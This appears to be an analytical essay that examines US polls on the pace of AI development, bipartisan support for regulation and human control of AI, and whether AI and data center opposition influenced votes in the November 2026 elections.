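People who say AI is developing too fast do not necessarily want the government to slow it down. AP-NORC did not ask what anyone should do about the pace. Many of these people would probably like a slowdown, and about two-thirds of Americans agree with one when pollsters ask directly, but people can want a slowdown without wanting the government to impose it. Majorities in both parties favor more regulation of AI and firm human control over it. The parties differ more on working with other countries and on how much it matters to compete with China.

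### From a judgment to a policy

The AP-NORC pace question measures only what people think of how fast AI is developing, but *The Epoch Times* reported the result as the share of people who think AI "should be slowed". A person can think rents are rising too fast and still oppose rent control, because they expect it to backfire or don't trust the city to run it. Likewise, someone can think AI is developing too fast and doubt that Congress would improve matters.

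A person who wants the government to slow AI down has to believe that AI is moving fast, that this is bad, that slowing it would help, and that the government should do it. Kelly Opp, the New Mexico Republican who is not bothered by the speed, accepts only the first. She told Ortutay and Sanders that AI "progresses fast on its own".

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more over whether AI's speed is bad than over how fast it is moving. In March, 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected. That 7-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it is much smaller than the 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI is moving "too fast".

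The pace question also doesn't identify people who are comfortable with AI's current pace but want stricter rules.

### What AP-NORC asked about the government

AP-NORC asked separately how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders give the approximate results for all adults, and they and Labow compare the parties' answers.

| Goal for the government | Adults calling it extremely or very important | Party difference |
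|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Minimizing environmental harm | More than half | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | More than half | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar |
| Competing with countries like China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

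Large majorities in both parties must consider the first two goals highly important. About 27% of adults lean toward neither party, judging by AP-NORC's July survey. Even if all of them called human control highly important, about 73% of Democrats and Republicans together would have to say the same for the total to reach 80%. The parties also agree about innovation, but that goal may not have a majority in either one.

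None of the six goals is to slow AI down, and some people who want human control evidently don't object to the pace. If about 80% of Republicans call human control highly important and 54% say "too fast", at least about 26% call human control highly important without saying "too fast".

People rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. At least 30% of adults must have rated both human control and innovation as highly important. The answers don't show which goal those people would give up if a safety rule delayed a useful product.

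Protecting workers might not require a slowdown either. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Slower AI development might protect his job for a while, but a law requiring a human driver in every truck might do the same without limiting how fast companies develop AI.

### Polls that ask about slowing down

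Polls that mention slowing AI find that majorities support it. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, so a question with balanced options might have produced a lower figure.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days before AP-NORC began its interviews, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So *The Epoch Times* may have described public opinion fairly well, even though it misdescribed the question.

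Not everyone who wants AI slowed down wants the government to do it. Public Citizen also cites an August 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI safety rules, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it. At least 16% of voters therefore wanted slower AI without supporting the agency, though some of them may have wanted Congress to act directly.

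Voters also give the industry a large role. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI and 51% said the same of the federal government. Respondents could choose both. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of Americans that month doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Someone with those doubts might prefer that the companies slow down on their own, which is roughly what David Sacks told them to do.

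People can also back a policy that would slow AI for reasons unrelated to its pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that by July, majorities in both parties opposed new data centers in their area. If enough places refused them, companies would have less computing power for developing AI. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll gave opponents of a local data center three reasons to choose from, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Many of them might accept the same data center in another state.

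### How the parties differ on regulation

More polls ask about regulating AI than about slowing it. The party gap on regulation depends heavily on the question:

| Poll (2026) | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 80% | 59% | 29 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 |
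| Balara, May | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% | 6 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads, or require disclosure | 86% | 86% | 83% | 3 |

The gap is 22 points or more when people rate the government's performance, and 6 points or less when they choose a goal or a specific rule. Republicans may be reluctant to say that a government run by their own party is doing too little, even if they would support the rules it hasn't passed. Public Citizen cites a result that fits this explanation. In it, 75% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI, a view they can express without directly criticizing the government. But different pollsters asked these questions, so the wording may not be the only reason the gap varies.

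Few people in either party want less regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much. The main difference was that 31% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. The parties split in much the same way on the pace question.

Much of this regulation, such as requiring labels on political ads, would not slow AI, but a law requiring months of safety tests before each release probably would. A person who tells a pollster that the government has done too little could have either kind of rule in mind.

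### What happens when the question names a cost?

People support regulation more easily when it seems to have no downside. Balara reports that in Fox's December 2025 poll, majorities across groups chose caution over racing to stay ahead of China. However, the question paired caution with managing risks to the United States and did not say that caution would mean losing to China.

The polling firm Change Research described the trade-off more plainly in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the US lead in AI to China (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). Republicans were more likely than Democrats or independents to oppose regulation, but more Republicans favored it than opposed it.

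The firm found stronger Republican support in March 2025, when majorities in every party group backed stricter rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. For 2026, Swartz says only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents. Republicans may have become less willing to accept the tradeoff, or losing to China may sound worse to them than becoming less competitive.

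Losing the lead is also less of a threat to people who don't think the United States has one. In June 2026, 12% of adults thought the country was more advanced than China in AI, while 36% thought China was more advanced, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%). Some Democrats may accept stricter rules because they see no lead to lose, though others who think the country is behind may want it to catch up.

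Voters do care about staying ahead of other countries on AI. In the 2025 Change Research survey, a majority supported keeping the US lead and slowing China's progress. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry group TechNet, found that 69% of registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI and could threaten America's long-term security. That question included the danger of falling behind but not the danger of going too fast, so it can't show which risk voters would accept. Change Research's trade-off question is better evidence of that.

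A smaller majority supports strict regulation when people have to weigh it against innovation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans in August wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The majority may be smaller than those in the table above because strict regulation goes further than what those questions proposed.

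In Fox's May poll, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. Younger voters were also less likely than older ones to call federal action on AI regulation urgent (69% versus 84%), according to Balara. Yet in December, younger people had been more likely than older people to choose caution over staying ahead of China. Perhaps they care less about competing with China but value the products that innovation brings.

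Age makes little difference to whether people think the government is doing enough to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 78% of Generation Z and 74% of baby boomers thought it was not doing enough. So even if young adults are now more likely than older ones to say "too fast", they are not clearly more likely to support regulation.

### Is agreement on human control cheap?

Few people would tell a pollster that they want AI to escape human control. The parties might therefore agree only that an obviously bad outcome should be avoided. There are a few ways to test this.

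Only about half of AP-NORC's respondents called innovation highly important, although few people oppose it. The 30-point gap between human control and innovation suggests that people care more about human control than about some other appealing goals.

In June 2026 Narrative Strategies, a consultancy, tested whether people choose loss of control when they can also choose other worries, by giving 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns about AI. Loss of human control over powerful AI systems concerned 46%, behind misinformation and scams (59%), privacy (50%) and jobs (48%). It concerned 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance. So a good deal of the 80% appears to be weakly held opinion, but the two parties still give similar answers.

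Democrats and Republicans also look similar when the pollster counts only the most worried people. In the same survey, about 43% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans were very concerned about AI making decisions about people without enough human judgment or a clear way to challenge mistakes. On many other AI questions, a party gap appears by this stricter measure.

Support for a specific policy is tested harder when the question includes an argument against it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows how much difference this can make. In its agree-or-disagree questions, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, and 82% agreed that companies should not yet build AI smarter than humans. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the framing, and was lowest for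 national-security testing of the most capable models.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that most of the policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Because the policies also differ, the drop from 86% to 59% doesn't isolate the effect of the objections. The institute is an advocacy group that wants more oversight, it chose the questions, and its 1,007 respondents came from opt-in panels. But its lowest figure matches the share who wanted strict regulation in the Rutgers survey, which makes its result at least plausible.

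Support can also hold up after people hear both sides at length, as it did in an August 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025). The survey's briefing described AI's positive results before the concerns. But it also mentioned bad actors using AI to take down energy grids or seize control of military weapons, and people who have just read that may be more willing than usual to support regulation.

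Republicans and Democrats therefore seem to share a worry about losing control of AI, but they have not agreed on a method for keeping it. Trump opposes a slowdown and Amodei called for one, yet Trump's "guardrails" and Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could both count as human control. An off switch would not necessarily slow AI development unless companies had to prove that it works before releasing a model.

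### Which policies would divide the parties?

Disclosure rules for AI in political ads are the clearest example of a policy with support in both parties, though the parties differ on how far to go. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans wanted to ban AI-generated images and audio from political ads, while 41% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans preferred to require disclosure. Only 12% of each party wanted no federal regulation of this content.

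Requiring an off switch would probably be popular in both parties too. Mandatory testing has 59% support overall, but Republicans could be split on it. For example, if 70% of Democrats and 60% of independents were in favor, Republican support would be a little under half.

Voters in the two parties have similar views on whether Washington or the states should lead on regulating AI, although Republican politicians are fighting over it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, 15% of each wanted the states to, and the rest were unsure. TechNet found that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy, close to the 78% who chose the federal government in Annenberg's survey, excluding those who were unsure. But people who want Washington to lead don't necessarily want it to block state laws while it passes none of its own.

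Environmental limits on AI would divide the parties more, since Democrats are more likely to rate that goal highly. The parties can still agree on a particular project, as Republican opposition to local data centers shows. But that Republican majority is narrow, at 54% with a margin of error between 5 and 6 points.

International coordination divides the parties most clearly. In Fox's May poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently, as Balara reports. Independents split evenly. The usual objection to a slowdown is that China would keep developing AI. An agreement with China would address that objection, but it would require the kind of cooperation that most Republicans in the Fox poll did not want.

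## Did views of AI move votes in the November 2026 elections?

There is no good evidence that views on the pace of AI changed many votes in November 2026. About three-quarters of voters opposed a data center in their community, and in one exit poll more than half called AI and data centers at least a major factor in their vote. But only 1% to 3% of people named either as the top issue. Democrats won Congress in an election where voters cared far more about prices, corruption and the war with Iran. Anger about data centers may have helped them in some close races, though nobody has shown that it did.

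### Which party did people trust on AI?

Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the election. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, 39% trusted neither, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. Since 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, at least about a quarter of Democrats must have held that view without trusting their own party more to handle AI.

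In the same poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. His other ratings were also poor. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) put his overall approval at 34% in July, so AI does not seem to have been a special weakness.

The parties also looked close in April, when Fox News asked registered voters which one would handle AI better. 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The margin of error on that 5-point lead is about 6 points. Almost everyone picked a party, presumably because Fox did not offer "neither" as an option.

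Offering "neither" as an answer hardly changes the balance between the parties. Among the 44% of AP-NORC's respondents who picked a party, Democrats led by 52% to 48%, compared with 53% to 47% in the Fox poll. But the option does show that many of these preferences are weak. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party, compared with about half in AP-NORC's. In Pew's July survey, Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. At most 27% can have said the same about economic policy, because 73% sided with one party or the other.

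Democrats may have had a clearer lead on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research exit poll in which they led by 21 points on the issue among battleground voters. But Climate Power, an advocacy group, released the result, and many of those voters had just voted for Democrats.

### How highly did voters rank AI?

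A voter who has a view on AI may not rank the issue highly, and even one who does may not vote differently because of it. For example, a lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers might truthfully call them a major factor and still vote as before.

Depending on the question, between 1% and 57% of people said that AI or data centers mattered to their vote. Lundry (2026) gathers most of these figures in *Data Center Doldrums*. Others come from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), which reports on a Newsweek discussion where the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, described the firm's results.

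| Survey | What people said about AI or data centers | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, half the sample | Influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor | 56% | Lundry |
| TrueDot, other half | Influenced their vote "a lot" or "some", after a yes-or-no question | 33% | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial factor | About 25% | Lundry |
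| NBC exit poll | Crucial factor | 23% | Lundry |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3% | Lundry |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

The high figures come from questions about one issue at a time, which let people call every issue important. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war with Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Only 56% said the same of AI and data centers.

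An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how easily these questions can exaggerate an issue's influence. TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, with funding from OpenAI. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In the half asked directly, 57% reported "a lot" or "some" influence, compared with 33% in the other half. A 24-point difference between groups of nearly a thousand people is too large to be due to chance. Apparently many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster first gives them an easy way to say it didn't.

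Asking for a single top issue has the opposite fault, because a person who blames data centers for a higher electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living". Reason also points out that 3% is a large increase from 2024, when almost nobody would have named data centers.

The exit polls are even less informative about views of AI itself. Lundry describes NBC's item as "AI and data centers", while Reason describes it as "AI data centers". A voter worried only about data center construction nearby could have said yes to either wording. None of the questions in the table is about the pace of AI.

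Cygnal's results show that people can hold a view on AI without giving it much weight when they vote. Respondents ranked AI last among the things that drove their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### Why did young voters back Democrats?

About three-quarters of voters under 30 supported the Democratic House candidate and about a quarter the Republican, according to the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 voters. Swenson, Rankin and Thomson-DeVeaux (2026) note in *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year* that young voters had split roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. In 2026, young voters were more likely than older voters to call the cost of living crucial and to think the United States was wrong to take military action against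 Iran. About 6 in 10 said that opposing Trump was one reason for their vote.

AI was a motive for some young voters. Swenson and colleagues mention some who had watched data center projects advance into their communities, but don't say how many were motivated by AI.

Polls before the election suggest that views of AI moved few votes. *Pre-midterm polls signal youth vote U-turn* (Lotz and Talev, 2026) reports a late October survey of 919 college students and recent alumni. When asked for the biggest threat facing America, 33% named Trump, 25% the cost of living and income inequality, and 4% AI. Many young adults worry about how AI will affect their job prospects, but few in this group seem to have considered it the country's main problem.

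Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, describe a Harvard survey with similar results. Among likely voters under 30, 63% said their vote was mainly to oppose Trump. Of all the young adults surveyed, 79% saw rising prices as a serious threat to their long-term finances, and 68% said the same of large corporations' power. In Alliance for Youth Power's *September 2026 youth survey* (2026) of 3,310 young voters in battleground states, respondents were also chiefly concerned about inflation and the economy, and many worried about political corruption.

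If 4% of young voters considered AI the biggest threat, as in the survey, and all of them had switched from Republican to Democrat because of it, the Democrats' lead among the young would have grown by 8 points. It grew by about 50. Some of that growth probably came from Republicans staying home. In the Harvard survey, 34% of young Republicans said they would definitely vote, down from 46% in 2022, while the share of young Democrats held at about 50%.

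AI could have influenced some votes indirectly, through worries about work. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the Newsweek discussion that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were starting. A pollster would probably record many of them as worried about the economy rather than AI.

### How did the data center measures do?

Opponents of data centers won almost every local vote on the issue on November 3. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, reports that the side favoring limits won 40 of the 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

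Lundry counts 47 measures that day, 46 of them won by the side favoring restrictions. Lundry lists seven moratoriums in Maine and Bonatesta three, which seems to explain part of the difference between their counts. Ballotpedia also reports 47 measures, but for the whole year up to November 13 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Most results were lopsided. In Lundry's count, the median winning share for the restricting side was about 77%. The measures drew roughly 260,000 votes altogether, a tiny and nonrandom part of the national electorate. In many of these places, residents had collected signatures to force a vote, usually because a developer was interested in the area.

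Republican and Democratic areas seem to have voted much the same way. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the Newsweek discussion that "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans" in the places that passed restrictions. His comment was an impression of the results, not a precinct-by-precinct analysis.

In the CBS News exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. At those rates, a town of 70% Republicans and 30% Democrats would be about 70% opposed, and a town with the opposite mix would be about 80% opposed. Opponents would win easily in both towns despite the party gap. The towns differ by only 10 points, compared with 25 points between individual Democrats and Republicans, because each town has supporters of both parties.

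The gap may also be fairly recent. In July, *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that views of data centers had become more negative and more partisan over six months. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) cited an August University of Massachusetts survey in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center.

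### Is opposing a data center a vote to slow AI?

Views of AI usually did not move votes in the November 2026 elections. In TrueDot's survey, as in the Quinnipiac poll, electricity bills were the most common complaint about data centers, named as the main worry by 23%, ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they were opposed, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use to these complaints.

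In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. Lundry reports that 40% opposed them nationally, 52% in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. If people mainly wanted to slow AI, they would object to a new data center wherever it was, since it adds the same computing power in any location.

Trump's strongest supporters are an even clearer example. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55% of people in his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and that 27% favored a pause. Only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles of their home, so at least about a quarter wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby.

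The wording on the ballot also mattered. Lundry found that the side favoring restrictions averaged 81% on advisory questions about data centers, but only 51% on rules about planning procedure that did not mention data centers. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 people voted on a rule of this kind. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

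Unease about AI still played some part. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and some participants in Cygnal's focus groups feared that the centers would expand surveillance. But we can't tell from the results of the measures which voters had these concerns and which were neighbors who only wanted a lower electricity bill.

### Candidates who campaigned on data centers

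Candidates talked about data centers much more than about the pace of AI. Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television ads featuring them, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In August, Garekar's *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (2026) reported that Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for the House in Pennsylvania, had compared the companies behind data centers to earlier industries that had "left us with their mess to clean up". A billboard for Jake Johnson, a Democrat in Minnesota, called for "lower prices, not data centers".

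Some of these candidates won prominent races. Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points in Ohio's Senate race after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had long held.

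Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that politicians of both parties had been backing away from data centers since the summer. Trump did not, and said in August that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center, "I would absolutely want it", because of the jobs and taxes.

Mamo noted that Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so a Democrat's victory after campaigning against data centers is not much evidence that the campaigning worked.

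There is even some evidence against it. Reason, which argues that data centers did matter, cites an ad analysis in which Democrats who emphasized them tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason suggests that Democrats could not stand out on the issue because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to use the issue, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the ads' effect.

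### Money from the AI industry

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that the AI industry's political groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Mills reports that one network, Leading the Future, whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025, and that its affiliates supported candidates in both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates) lost.

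Public First, a political group that favors AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The industry certainly got a poor return on its money. But the losses do not show that its support hurt the candidates it backed, because voters also rejected many Republicans who had no connection to the industry. A fair test would compare the Republicans it backed with those it did not back in similar districts.

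The sums were also small compared with other outside spending on the election. Outside groups reported spending $4.0 billion on House and Senate races through November 13, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026). Even if Leading the Future had spent all of its original $100 million on those races, that would be 2.5% of the total.

### Did data centers change any votes?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, since most voters who opposed the centers backed Democratic candidates. But most of these voters would have backed Democrats even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers.

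Suppose that 40% of voters were Democrats, 34% Republicans and 26% independents, that all Democrats and Republicans voted for their own party, and that independents split evenly. At the opposition rates for each group in the CBS exit poll, 76% of voters would oppose a local data center, which matches the poll's overall figure. About 59% of those opponents would vote Democratic, compared with 34% of everyone else, even though data centers did not influence anyone's vote in this example.

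CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans, so for most of them the issue was not enough to change their vote.

A small number of switchers could still matter, because each 1% of voters who move from one party to the other changes the lead by 2 points. If 3% of voters ranked data centers first and a quarter of them switched to the Democrats for that reason, the Democratic lead would grow by 1.5 points. To produce Brown's entire five-point margin in Ohio, 2.5% of voters would have had to switch. That is most of the 3%, but Ohio had 21 of Lundry's 47 local measures, so the issue may have mattered more there than nationally. Some people who ranked prices first may also have switched because they blamed data centers for their bills.

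The Massachusetts survey researchers argue that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. That is plausible, but their August poll measured opposition to data centers, not changes in how people voted. Better evidence would come from interviewing the same voters before and after they heard about a candidate's position on AI, or from showing randomly chosen voters different positions for otherwise identical candidates. Either study could ask separately about the pace of AI and about data centers, which the election surveys did not do.
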